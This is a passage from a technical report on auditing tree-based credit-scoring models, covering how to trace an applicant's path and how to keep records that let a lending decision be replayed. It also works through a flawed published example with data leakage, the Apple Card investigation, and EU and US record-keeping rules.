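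6. Do the same for every other tree.
7. For a boosted model, add all the leaf values to the base value. For a random forest, average them. Compare the result with the model's own output.

If the two results in step 7 differ, the reviewer has made a mistake or has traced a different model from the one that scored the applicant. Tracing takes one comparison at each level of a tree, so a computer can trace an applicant through even Zhao and Cochran's boosted model almost instantly.

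Machine-learning libraries can do part of the tracing. scikit-learn has one function that returns the nodes an applicant passed through and another that returns the leaf the applicant reached. XGBoost's scoring guide, *Prediction*, describes an option that returns the leaf number in every tree and another that returns the log-odds before conversion to a probability.

A trace can follow the wrong branch when a value equals the threshold or is missing. scikit-learn sends a value equal to the threshold left, whereas XGBoost sends it right, so an applicant with exactly 50% utilisation may take different branches in the two libraries even when both split at 50. If a value is missing, the reviewer needs to know the default direction at each node.

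An applicant can also take a different branch when the model runs in a database, because XGBoost stores thresholds as 32-bit numbers and most databases use more precise ones. *Float precision*, a help page for the R package tidypredict, which turns trained models into database queries, gives an example from another tree program, where a training value of 6.226 became a threshold of 6.2259998. The original model converts an applicant's 6.226 to the same 32-bit number and treats the two as equal, but the database treats 6.226 as larger and takes the other branch. Such ties are rare for precise measurements and more common for rounded values, such as ages in whole years and amounts in cents, which make up much of a credit file.

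### A worked model

This invented model has three trees and four features. Utilisation is the share of the applicant's revolving credit in use. Late payments and the age of the credit file come from the credit bureau. Inquiries are recent requests by lenders to see the file, usually because the applicant has applied for credit elsewhere.

| Tree | First test | Second test | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
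| 1 | Utilisation at most 50% | No late payments | −0.4 |
| 1 | Utilisation at most 50% | Any late payment | +0.3 |
| 1 | Utilisation above 50% | File 3 years or older | +0.3 |
| 1 | Utilisation above 50% | File younger than 3 years | +1.1 |
| 2 | Any late payment | – | +0.6 |
| 2 | No late payments | At most 2 inquiries | −0.3 |
| 2 | No late payments | More than 2 inquiries | +0.2 |
| 3 | Utilisation at most 70% | – | −0.2 |
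| 3 | Utilisation above 70% | At most 2 inquiries | +0.1 |
| 3 | Utilisation above 70% | More than 2 inquiries | +0.5 |

The base value is a log-odds of −2.0, or a default probability of about 12%. The lender rejects applicants above 20%, or a log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386.

The applicant has a utilisation of 82%, no late payments, a 2-year-old file and 4 inquiries. The trace has six tests:

| Tree | Feature | Applicant's value | Threshold | Result | Leaf value | Running total |
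|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | | | | | −2.0 |
| 1 | Utilisation | 82% | 50% | Above | | |
| 1 | Age of file | 2 years | 3 years | Younger | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | Late payments | 0 | 0 | None | | |
| 2 | Inquiries | 4 | 2 | More | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| 3 | Utilisation | 82% | 70% | Above | | |
| 3 | Inquiries | 4 | 2 | More | +0.5 | −0.2 |

$$F(x) = -2.0 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = -0.2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.2}} = 0.45$$

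The estimated default probability is 45%, more than twice the cutoff, so the lender refuses.

The running total passes −1.386 at tree 1, but this does not show that tree 1 caused the refusal, because the trees can be added in any order. If the reviewer adds trees 2 and 3 first, the total reaches −1.3, which is above the cutoff without tree 1. Deriving reasons for the refusal from the leaf values therefore requires a further method.

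A second applicant has the same utilisation and file age, but one late payment and only 2 inquiries. This applicant's leaves are +1.1, +0.6 and +0.1, which also add up to 1.8, so the estimate is again 45%. A reviewer who sees only scores cannot distinguish these two people, although one has paid late and the other has not.

Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, builds on this comparison by treating each applicant's list of leaf values as coordinates, here (1.1, 0.2, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.6, 0.1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (0, −0.4, +0.4), so the two applicants reach different leaves in trees 2 and 3, and the differences cancel. In general, the gap between two people's log-odds comes only from the trees in which they reach different leaves.

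Luzio tested how well such a table can be checked without the model or the training data. For 2,060 cases from five data sets, a program given only a list of contributions recovered the difference between two people's log-odds to within 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. An auditor can therefore check the arithmetic of a decision without running the model, but still needs the model file to check that the leaf values belong to the approved model and that the applicant reached those leaves. Luzio also notes that retraining the model produces a different set of coordinates, so a list of leaf values means little without the version of the model it came from.

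### The region the paths mark out

Each test on a path excludes some possible applicants. To reach the leaf worth +1.1 in tree 1, for example, an applicant must have a utilisation above 50% and a file younger than 3 years. The set of all inputs that reach the same leaf is the box of that path. The combined region for applicant *x* is the overlap of the boxes in all *M* trees:

$$R(x) = \bigcap_{m=1}^{M} B_m(x)$$

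Here *B_m(x)* is the set of inputs that land in the same leaf as *x* in tree *m*. To compute the region, a program goes through the trace and keeps, for each feature, the highest threshold that the applicant's value exceeded and the lowest one that it did not.

For the refused applicant, the region is:

- utilisation above 70%
- no late payments
- a credit file younger than 3 years
- more than 2 inquiries

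The 50% utilisation test in tree 1 is redundant because the 70% test in tree 3 is stricter. Everyone in this region gets the same log-odds, −0.2. That includes an applicant with 71% utilisation, a file almost 3 years old and 3 inquiries, and an applicant with 99% utilisation, a file opened last month and 12 inquiries. An experienced underwriter would probably want to treat these two applicants differently, and might ask the developer whether the data support such a coarse grouping.

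The idea of overlapping boxes goes back at least to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), which used it to check whether a small change in an input can alter a model's decision. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) formally sets out the consequences, which are that the regions of a tree ensemble cover every possible input, do not overlap, and each have a constant prediction.

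In the worked model, the leaves give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, but only 17 are possible. The others require contradictory values, such as utilisation of at most 50% in tree 1 and above 70% in tree 3, so a list of the 17 possible regions describes the model completely. The lender approves applicants in 6 of these regions and refuses them in the other 11. The estimates run from 5% (utilisation of at most 50%, no late payments, at most 2 inquiries) to 55% (utilisation above 70%, a late payment, a young file and more than 2 inquiries). A reviewer can compare neighbouring regions and confirm that higher utilisation, a late payment, an extra inquiry or a younger file never lowers the estimate.

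Nobody can do this for a large credit model, because the number of regions grows too quickly with the number of trees. Even checking whether some input close to an applicant's would get a different decision is hard. According to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, an exact answer for *K* trees with up to *n* leaves each and *d* features takes time that grows as *n*ᴷ or (2*Kn*)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. By contrast, finding one known applicant's region takes a single pass through the trace. That region has at most two bounds per feature, however many trees there are. In a model with thousands of thresholds, it will be very small and may contain none of the lender's other customers.

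### XtracTree: turning trees into rules

In *XtracTree*, Charlier, who worked at the National Bank of Canada, and Makarenkov (2021) applied path tracing to a bank's process for approving models. They write that a project affecting a bank's credit risk can take more than three years to go live, and that internal validators, external auditors and the regulator all have to approve the model. They thought these reviewers would more readily accept a machine-learning model they could read as if-then rules.

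Their program writes every node of every tree as a line of Python. A line for a test gives the feature, the threshold and the two possible next nodes, and a line for a leaf returns a probability. The function does not need the machine-learning library, so staff can rewrite it for SAS, Spark or a spreadsheet. A separate function combines the probabilities from the trees. Another prints the path for one client, with plain labels in place of field names, or the tests that a group of clients, such as a family, have in common. Charlier and Makarenkov chose random forests because they considered predictions from the boosting programs XGBoost and LightGBM harder to validate, but they note that the approach also works for boosted trees.

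They could not publish the bank's data, so they used loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online. The public file contained 890,000 loans and 75 features. They kept only loans that borrowers had repaid in full or that Lending Club had charged off (written off as a loss), and set aside 30% of these for testing. They used the rest to train a single decision tree, with at most 5 tests per path and 10 leaves, and a random forest of 5 trees, with at most 10 tests per path.

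For six clients, the probabilities from the rules and from both original classifiers agreed to three decimal places, and so did the summary statistics. This is a sensible check on the conversion, but a fairly easy one to pass, since the rules contain the same thresholds and leaf values as the models.

Charlier and Makarenkov estimate that XtracTree cut the time and staff effort needed to deliver AI projects at the bank by up to 50%. A saving is plausible because validators receive a fixed set of rules that engineers can run on any system. However, the paper does not report the number of projects, the time each took or a comparison with projects that did not use XtracTree, so the figure is closer to an informed impression than a measurement.

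### Reading the published rules as a validator

Charlier and Makarenkov printed the rules of the single decision tree, so outsiders can review it. The first test is whether a field named "recoveries" is above 0.005. If it is, the tree immediately returns a probability of 1.0.

The definitions are in Lending Club's data dictionary, which RDocumentation's *lendingclub* reproduces. The tree uses seven fields:

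| Field | Meaning | Number of tests | Available before the loan starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| recoveries | Money recovered after a charge-off | 1 | No |
| last_pymnt_amnt | Amount of the last payment received | 2 | No |
| total_pymnt | Payments received to date | 1 | No |
| total_rec_prncp | Principal received to date | 2 | No |
| all_util | Balances as a share of credit limits on all accounts | 1 | Yes |
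| term | Number of monthly payments, 36 or 60 | 1 | Yes |
| funded_amnt | Amount committed to the loan | 1 | Yes, once investors commit |

Six of the nine tests use information that exists only after the borrower has the money. Recoveries come even later. LendingClub's *Collection of Monthly Payments* explains that a loan generally enters default once it is more than 120 days overdue and is charged off by day 150. A positive value for recoveries therefore means the loan has already failed, which is the outcome the model should predict.

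The other leaked fields reveal the outcome less directly, but their effect is easy to see on a decision path. The tree gives a default probability of 99.6% to borrowers who received more than $9,012.50 and had paid back no more than $10,010.35. Almost everyone in that group still owed money when the payments stopped. Borrowers whose last payment was above $1,214.60 get a probability of 0.3%, probably because many of them paid off the remaining balance at once.

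Charlier and Makarenkov also printed the path of one borrower, who received $7,200, had paid $2,349.84 in total and last paid $235.42, which looks like about ten monthly instalments. The data contain only finished loans, so a borrower who had repaid less than a third of the loan must have defaulted. The tree returns 31.1% because it compares each field with a fixed threshold and never compares the payments with the loan amount.

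A validator should also run a new applicant through the tree. On the day of application the applicant has made no payments, so recoveries, the last payment and the payment totals are zero. An applicant with ordinary card balances goes left at recoveries and the last payment, right at all_util and left at total payments, and ends at the test on loan size. The estimate is 31.1% for a loan of up to $9,012.50 and 99.6% for anything larger. Income, past delinquencies and the length of the credit history make no difference. An applicant with almost no debt who wants a 36-month loan gets 99.4%. The tree is therefore useless for lending, even if it fits the historical data closely.

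To look for leaks, a reviewer can trace a few dozen applicants using their data as it stood on the day of application, and mark every test at which they all take the same branch. Some of these tests will be harmless because they pick out rare cases. But if no applicant could ever take the other branch with application-day data, the test almost certainly uses information recorded after the application.

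Researchers knew about the leaks in these data before XtracTree. Namvar, Siami and colleagues (2018), in *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment*, removed recoveries, collection fees, the last payment and the payment totals from Lending Club's 2016 and 2017 data, and noted that few studies had considered the problem. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) still listed the last payment amount among its model's inputs. *The Challenger* (2025), which studies when a lender should switch models to use new data, excludes fields with information from after the loan was issued.

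Researchers disagree somewhat about borderline fields. Namvar and colleagues also removed the interest rate and the grade that Lending Club gave each loan. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 19 public data sets on default, keeps the default probability that the lender Bondora estimated when it made each loan. Either choice can be right, because a model can use the lender's price only if it runs after the lender sets it.

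Bondora's data also illustrate how much leaks can inflate a model's results. Liashkov and colleagues removed 31 columns that held information from after the outcome. A boosted model reached an AUC of 0.768 with the 46 legitimate features and 1.000 with 30 of the leaked columns alone. Their earlier statistical screen, which flags columns with an AUC above 0.95 by themselves, catches only the remaining leaked column. They now check whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application, and a validator can do the same at each step of a path.

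XtracTree's random forest has a similar leak, which also reverses the direction of an effect. The first printed tree tests whether the borrower has more than five revolving accounts with a balance. Borrowers with five or fewer get a predicted risk of 5.2% or 6.9%, depending on how many accounts they opened in the past year. For those with more than five, the tree tests for a fee for collecting a written-off debt, and returns 33.3% if there was one and 3.2% if not. A new applicant cannot have a collection fee on a loan that does not exist yet, so owing money on more than five revolving accounts lowers the applicant's predicted risk in this tree to 3.2%.

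The test on fees probably moved many of the defaulters with more than five such accounts into the 33.3% leaf, which made the rest of that group look safe. The tree has no such test for borrowers with fewer accounts, so their leaves still include all the defaulters. A feature-importance chart might have ranked the collection fee highly, but it would not have shown that the fee also distorts the effect of a legitimate feature.

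The paper also uses labels inconsistently. In the text, 1 stands for a loan repaid in full and 0 for a charge-off, but a chart caption reverses them. The caption must be right, because the leaf for recoveries returns 1.0 and only charged-off loans have recoveries. A programmer who followed the text would approve the worst applicants and refuse the best. The plain-language paths use the label "Recovery fee under collection" for both the money recovered after a charge-off and the fee for collecting it.

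Two thresholds also differ. The printed rules split the last payment at 1,214.600 and total payments at 10,010.350, but the client's path has 1,214.175 and 9,975.0903. The other three thresholds on the path match, and the differences are too large to be rounding, so the rules and the path probably come from separate training runs. The client reaches the same leaf either way, but some borrowers would not. For example, a borrower with ordinary card balances might receive $9,500 and repay it in full in regular instalments, with total payments of $10,000. Under the printed rules, that total is below the threshold and the borrower gets 99.6%. With the threshold from the client's path, and the rest of the tree unchanged, it is above the threshold and the borrower gets 9.6%.

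The forest rules that Charlier and Makarenkov printed cannot come from the forest they tested. They describe five trees with up to ten tests per path, but the printed rules cover three trees with two tests per path. The average of those three trees can only fall between 3.8% and 16.8%, whereas the tested forest's reported probabilities include 0.9% and 100%. Two more trees would not explain the difference, even if they returned 0 or 1 for everyone. The printed procedure for combining trees also adds up their probabilities without dividing by the number of trees. For the client whose path through the forest appears in the paper, the three leaves give 3.2%, 7.3% and 6.2%, which add up to 16.7% and average 5.6%.

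Even the statistics that show a perfect match contain an error. The reported probabilities have a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.363, but the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot exceed about 0.055.

None of this shows that the National Bank of Canada's own models had similar problems, since those models and their data are confidential. To their credit, Charlier and Makarenkov printed the rules, without which outsiders could have found very little of this. They also published their code, with scripts for repeating the experiments, in *Extract Tree from Bagging Classifiers*.

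### Faults that a replication test repeats

Charlier and Makarenkov report a difference of 0.000 between the rules and the model in every comparison. They would have got the same result with a sound model, because a replication test compares two copies of a model, and here both copies have the same leaked fields and reversed effects. The score doesn't reveal the problem either, since 31.1% is an ordinary estimate for a risky borrower. Someone has to look at the tests that produced the estimate to notice that it depends on payments the applicant has not made yet.

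An applicant's path can also show that a model uses a forbidden input. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their fairness method with a loan model of three trees that takes income, race and age as inputs. An applicant with an income of 500, race code 1 and an age of 40 gets leaf values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which convert to a 91% probability of eligibility. The score is unremarkable, and an exact copy of the model would reproduce it, but the applicant's path through the first tree includes a test on race, which US law does not allow lenders to use in credit decisions. A validation team should first search the full list of rules for such fields, which is quicker than reading paths. The team can then use the paths to identify the applicants whose estimates the field affected.

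A path shows which fields the model used, but a field's name can be misleading. Lending Club's data include the first three digits of the borrower's postcode, and a reviewer cannot tell from a test on those digits whether they are a proxy for race. A field with a harmless name can also leak the outcome. In a set of US small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found that 3.6% of loans with a term divisible by 12 months had defaulted, against 87.7% of the others, probably because the recorded term changed when a loan ended early. A test on the loan's term looks legitimate, so the clue on a path would be oddly placed thresholds, such as one just below 84 months and another just above.

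Traces can also be too long to read. A model with 200 trees of depth 4 can produce 800 tests for one applicant, and *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) argues that nobody can trace such a prediction to a single readable set of rules. A program can still check the whole trace and flag tests on forbidden fields, tests on fields that the lender fills in later, and tests that send every new applicant down the same branch, so that the reviewer reads only those. It is less clear whether traces help people in practice. Luzio acknowledges that he has shown that his tables are exact, but not that they help compliance staff.

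A trace can also reveal that two systems use different numbers of trees. XGBoost can stop training when additional trees no longer improve the results on separate data, but the model file may still contain the last few trees, added after the best result. According to XGBoost, its native Python interface then uses every tree by default, while its R and scikit-learn interfaces use only those up to the best result. Suppose a file has 1,000 trees and the best result came at tree 950. One system might give an applicant a 19.9% default probability and another 20.1%. With a 20% cutoff, the first would approve the loan and the second would refuse it. A replication test would detect the difference, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for rounding. The traces would show the cause, because one contains 950 leaf values and the other 1,000.

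## Recording a decision so that it can be run again

A replay reruns a past decision from stored records to confirm that it gives the same result. This works only if the lender has kept records from each step of the decision. Before the model's trees produce a score, the lender buys a credit report, turns it into features and handles missing data. Afterwards, it applies a cutoff and policy rules, and an employee may review the case.

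### One application from start to finish

Suppose the refused applicant from the worked model applied on 3 March 2026. A complete record would look roughly like this:

| Step | What the lender stores |
|---|---|
| Data pulled | The application form and the credit report as they arrived, with the time |
| Features computed | Utilisation 82%, late payments 0, file age 2 years, inquiries 4, and the version of the code that computed them |
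| Missing values | None here, otherwise the code the bureau sent and the value the model received |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the model file, the software version and the number of trees |
| Score | The leaf reached in each tree, and the log-odds, −0.2 |
| Calibration | None here, otherwise its version and the adjusted estimate |
| Cutoff | 20%, with the date it took effect |
| Policy rules | Every rule, its version and its result |
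| Human override | None here, otherwise who decided, what they saw and why |
| Reasons sent | The notice itself and the date it went out |

The credit report is the most important record to keep because the lender cannot easily get the same report again. Bureaus update their files as creditors report new balances, so a request a year later returns a different report. If the applicant complains that the 82% was wrong, a lender that kept only that figure cannot tell whether the bureau sent a wrong balance or the lender's own system misread a correct one.

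The record needs each feature's definition as well as its value. Suppose the 82% is a $4,100 balance on a $5,000 limit, and the applicant closed a second card with a $5,000 limit in January. If the code still counts the closed card's limit, utilisation is 41%. The applicant then falls in leaves worth −0.4, +0.2 and −0.2, the estimate drops from 45% to 8%, and the lender approves. If a developer later changes this definition, replays that use the current code will give different results.

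Codes for missing values cause similar trouble. Suppose a bureau sends 99 for late payments when a person has no payment history. An applicant with 30% utilisation on a new card and one inquiry has an estimated risk of 5% if the lender converts the code to zero. If 99 enters the model as a count of late payments, the estimate is 21% and the lender refuses the application. A record of only the final value doesn't show how the code was converted, so the lender should keep the code as well.

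A name such as "version 3" does not identify a model reliably, because somebody can overwrite the file and keep the name. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. Calibration needs its own version number, since lenders can refit it without changing the trees. Suppose a calibration step subtracts 0.2 from every log-odds. For an applicant with light card use and one late payment, this lowers the log-odds from −1.3 to −1.5, and the probability of default from 21% to 18%. If the lender's cutoff is 20%, a replay that skips the step refuses an applicant who was approved.

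Policy rules can refuse an applicant regardless of the score. A lender might refuse anyone with an open bankruptcy, or anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. If such a rule refuses an applicant with an estimated risk of 5%, the path through the trees would look entirely favourable and would not explain the refusal. The software should run every rule and store each result. If it stops at the first failure, nobody can tell later whether the applicant would have passed without that rule. Since SR 26-2 does not cover such rules, some banks may not track their versions as carefully as those of their models.

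When an employee overrides the result, the system should store the new decision alongside the original. If it overwrites the original, the replayed result will differ from the stored one, and the employee's decision will look like a model error. The lender should also keep the text of the notice, since the wording assigned to a reason code can change.

All this takes little space. Even with 1,414 trees, the leaf numbers for one applicant fit in a few kilobytes.

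### Re-performance and the replay test

The auditing standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, distinguish several ways of checking a company's work, including inquiry, recalculation and re-performance. Inquiry means asking staff what happened, recalculation means checking the arithmetic in a document, and re-performance means independently carrying out a procedure or control that the company originally carried out. The PCAOB does not regard inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control works.

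Asking a lender why it refused someone credit is an inquiry, and adding up the stored leaf values is a recalculation. Re-performance repeats every step from the stored credit report to the decision, on a copy of the system that the developers do not operate.

The auditor begins by checking that the records are complete. If the lender received 10,000 applications in a month and has 9,940 records, the 60 missing records are themselves an audit finding, and they may not be a random sample of the applications.

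Then comes the sample. If none of *n* randomly chosen replays fails, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *q*, where

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

If 59 randomly sampled decisions all replay correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, *q*, is about 5%. With 299 it is about 1%. For a lender that decides 400,000 applications a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 4,000 failed replays. Replaying a decision takes little computing, so it makes sense to replay all of them and to sample only for work that needs a person, such as computing features by hand from the credit report or reading override files. That sample should include extra applicants close to the cutoff, applicants with missing values, and some from each version of the model.

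When a decision is run again, the features, leaf numbers and final decision should match the record exactly. The log-odds can differ slightly, because software may add the leaf values in a different order or at a different precision. A tolerance of 0.00001 is generous for most models, and a difference of that size changes a 20% estimate by less than two millionths. Comparing only the scores could miss a replay that loaded the wrong person's file. In the worked model, for example, two applicants both scored 45% but have different leaves.

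When a replay fails, the first step at which it departs from the record narrows down the cause:

| First difference | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Features | Later data, changed feature code, different treatment of missing-value codes |
| Leaves | Rounding, ties, default branches, wrong model file |
| Log-odds | Wrong base value or wrong number of trees |
| Decision | Calibration, a moved cutoff, a changed policy rule, an override |

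A decision that the auditor cannot replay counts as a failure. If 15 of 300 sampled applications have no stored credit report and the other 285 replays match the original decisions, the failure rate is 5%, not zero. When a replay gives a different decision, the lender should find every application the same fault affected and decide them again.

It is safer to replay each application twice, once on the software that was live at the time and once on the version the lender approved. If the first run matches the recorded decision and the second does not, the lender kept good records but was running software it had not approved. Engineers should not keep adjusting a replay to make it match the record, because they may copy the original fault.

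### Technical causes of failed replays

Rounding is the cause of replay errors that is easiest to overlook. Suppose an applicant owes $2,001 on a $4,000 limit and has a 2-year-old file, no late payments and 4 inquiries. Utilisation is 50.025%, just above the threshold in tree 1, and the estimate is 29%. If the lender's log keeps one decimal place, the replay uses 50.0%, takes the other branch and returns 8%. Rounding a threshold when copying the rules into another system has the same effect. Lenders can prevent these errors by storing the balance and the limit, or the exact number the model received, and by exporting thresholds at full precision. XGBoost's 32-bit thresholds need the same care when the replay runs in a database.

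Translating "at most" as "less than" sends every applicant whose value equals a threshold down the wrong branch. Suppose an applicant has 82% utilisation, a 5-year-old credit file, no late payments and 2 inquiries. Under the worked model's rule, "at most 2 inquiries", the estimate is 13%. If a programmer writes "less than 2" instead, the estimate becomes 27% and the lender refuses the applicant.

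Blank values can produce the same two estimates. Suppose this applicant's inquiry count is missing and the model learned in training to send missing counts to the "at most 2" side. In SQL, the language of most databases, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, so a rule of the form "if at most 2, go left, otherwise go right" sends every blank to the right, whatever the model learned. Separately, XGBoost treats the empty cells of a sparse table, a format that leaves out zeros to save space, as missing. If the replay uses a different format from the live system, an applicant with no late payments can become one whose late payments are unknown.

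Old model files may also fail to load. Python programmers often save a trained model with a tool called pickle, but scikit-learn does not support opening such a file in a different version of the library. XGBoost's documentation recommends the library's own file format for long-term storage for a similar reason. A lender that wants to replay a decision two years later should archive the software along with the model.

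The largest errors probably come from recomputing features with later data, because company databases tend to hold current values and feature code often measures time from today's date. Suppose someone replays the refused applicant's case in April 2027. By then the file is more than 3 years old, and the four inquiries have dropped out of the 12-month count. The leaves are +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, so the log-odds is −1.9 and the estimate is 13%. The replay approves an applicant the lender refused, although the model is identical and every number is correct as of April 2027. To avoid this, the code must take the application date as an input and the lender must keep the original report.

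### The Apple Card investigation

A well-known public review of individual credit decisions used neither a replay nor a trace. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service staff at Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, could not explain the difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021.

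The investigators ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications, made between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They also had the bank explain its decision for each person who had complained to the Department. The bank named the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, income, utilisation or missed payments, and the Department judged the decisions consistent with the bank's credit policy. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had quite different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

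The second part was mostly what auditors call inquiry, which the investigators backed up with documents and the bank's written policy. The report does not describe rerunning any complainant's application. A list of factors that fits the policy is weaker evidence than a rerun, because a bank could pick plausible factors after the fact for almost any applicant. Income and utilisation could both be on the list and still not explain a 20-fold gap. The regression makes systematic discrimination less likely, but it cannot show that the bank processed any one application correctly.

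The disputed decisions in this case included credit limits as well as refusals, but the Department notes that US law requires lenders to explain only refusals. A lender that kept full records only for the people it refused could not have answered the original complaint.

Within days of the complaints, the bank reviewed two women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. Without a record of the reviewers' reasons, nobody could later tell whether the original limits were mistakes or the new ones were exceptions.

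Goldman Sachs ran a "second look" programme for applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. They could let the bank see their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods Apple had on file, and those it approved received a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank later ended the programme because the data did not improve accuracy. Replaying these applications through the ordinary model would result in refusals for all of them, so the record has to show which route each application took.

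### What the EU AI Act will require

In Europe, keeping such records will become a specific legal duty. The EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same list. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

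From then on, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the provision from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act does not list the inputs, versions and rule results needed for a replay. A lender could log only the time of each request and any errors, argue that it has met the duty, and still be unable to reproduce a refusal.

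The provider, which develops the system, must also write technical documentation before launch and keep it for ten years. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, make sure the input data they control are relevant and representative, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in the decision. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

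*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists evidence of human oversight: a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisation chart does not prove that oversight exists. For a credit model, the override file can supply much of this evidence if it also includes cases that an employee reviewed and left unchanged.

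The Act requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for lending, because a default takes a year or more to appear and the validation team needs the original inputs to study it. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority has compared the Act with financial services law and considers the Act's monitoring and logging duties complementary to existing ones.

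The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An explanation of the system's role has to cover more than the model's trees. If a policy rule caused the refusal, an honest explanation would include the fact that the score played no part.

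This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it seems to cover no decisions. The date comes from *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. It still stands because the July amendment postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the postponed parts include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so no system falls in that class in the meantime, according to a working paper on the proposal at the Council of the EU.

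The Act also exempts systems that lenders put into service before 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exemption extends to the duty to explain. It gives lenders a reason to launch early and then change little, which is a poor incentive for models that need regular retraining. Before relying on the exemption, lenders will want to know whether yearly retraining on new loans, with the same features, counts as a significant change in design.

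### US retention rules

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For most business credit the period is 12 months. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends.

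The rule covers "recorded information used in evaluating the application", which clearly includes the credit report and probably the computed features. It does not mention the model file, the feature code or the software, so a lender could comply and still be unable to rerun the decision. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on models does not fill this gap. It describes documentation as useful for continuity and for following up on recommendations and exceptions, but sets no retention period.

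Applicants can generally sue for credit discrimination for up to five years, but a lender may delete the records nearly three years before that period ends. Deletion also hurts a lender that did nothing wrong, since it can no longer show how it reached the decision. Five years seems a sensible minimum for keeping the replay record, subject to privacy law and tight controls on who can read old credit reports.

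### Models the reviewer cannot see

Many lenders buy their scores from a vendor that treats the model as a trade secret. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its estimates with outcomes. Staff or an outside party can do the validation. If the vendor adapts the model to the bank's business, the bank should document and justify the changes.

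A lender can replay a decision from a vendor's hidden model only with the vendor's help. The lender stores exactly what it sent, exactly what came back and the vendor's version number, and the contract has to require the vendor to keep old versions available for long enough. The lender can also send the same few hundred invented applicants every week. If any score changes without notice, the vendor has changed something. These tests show whether the model's scores are consistent, but not what they are based on.

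Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, worked out how much an auditor can learn about a hidden model if its owner returns an explanation with each decision. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing that feature alone can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature until one pair gets different decisions. This takes a long time if such pairs are rare.

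An auditor can check whether a single decision tree uses a particular feature if the owner returns the decision path for each applicant the auditor sends. If the feature appears on the first path, the search is over. Otherwise, the auditor picks a test on the path at random, changes only the value it checks so that the applicant takes the other branch, and sends the altered applicant. If the altered applicant would only follow a path already seen, the auditor starts again with a new random applicant. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether tree 1 of the worked model uses file age. The path for an applicant with 30% utilisation tests utilisation and late payments. Raising utilisation to 60% leads to a path that tests file age, so two queries are enough.

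In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but the average is much lower. Yadav and colleagues trained trees on a public data set of credit card defaults and ran the search for the applicant's sex 1,000 times on each:

| Maximum depth of tree | Nodes | Nodes that test sex | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
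| 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 629 | 6 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison somewhat favours the path-based search, which stops as soon as it finds a test on sex, whereas random testing needs a pair with different outcomes. A tree can test sex and reach the same decision on both sides, and only the path-based search would count that. The difference matters little for a US lender, because the law bars it from considering an applicant's sex at all.

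Simpler models take fewer queries to audit. For a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression on raw features with a fixed cutoff, Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough to tell whether the model uses a given feature, if the owner returns the closest applicant who would get the opposite decision. The difference between the two applicants is proportional to the model's weights, so any feature on which they match has a weight of zero.

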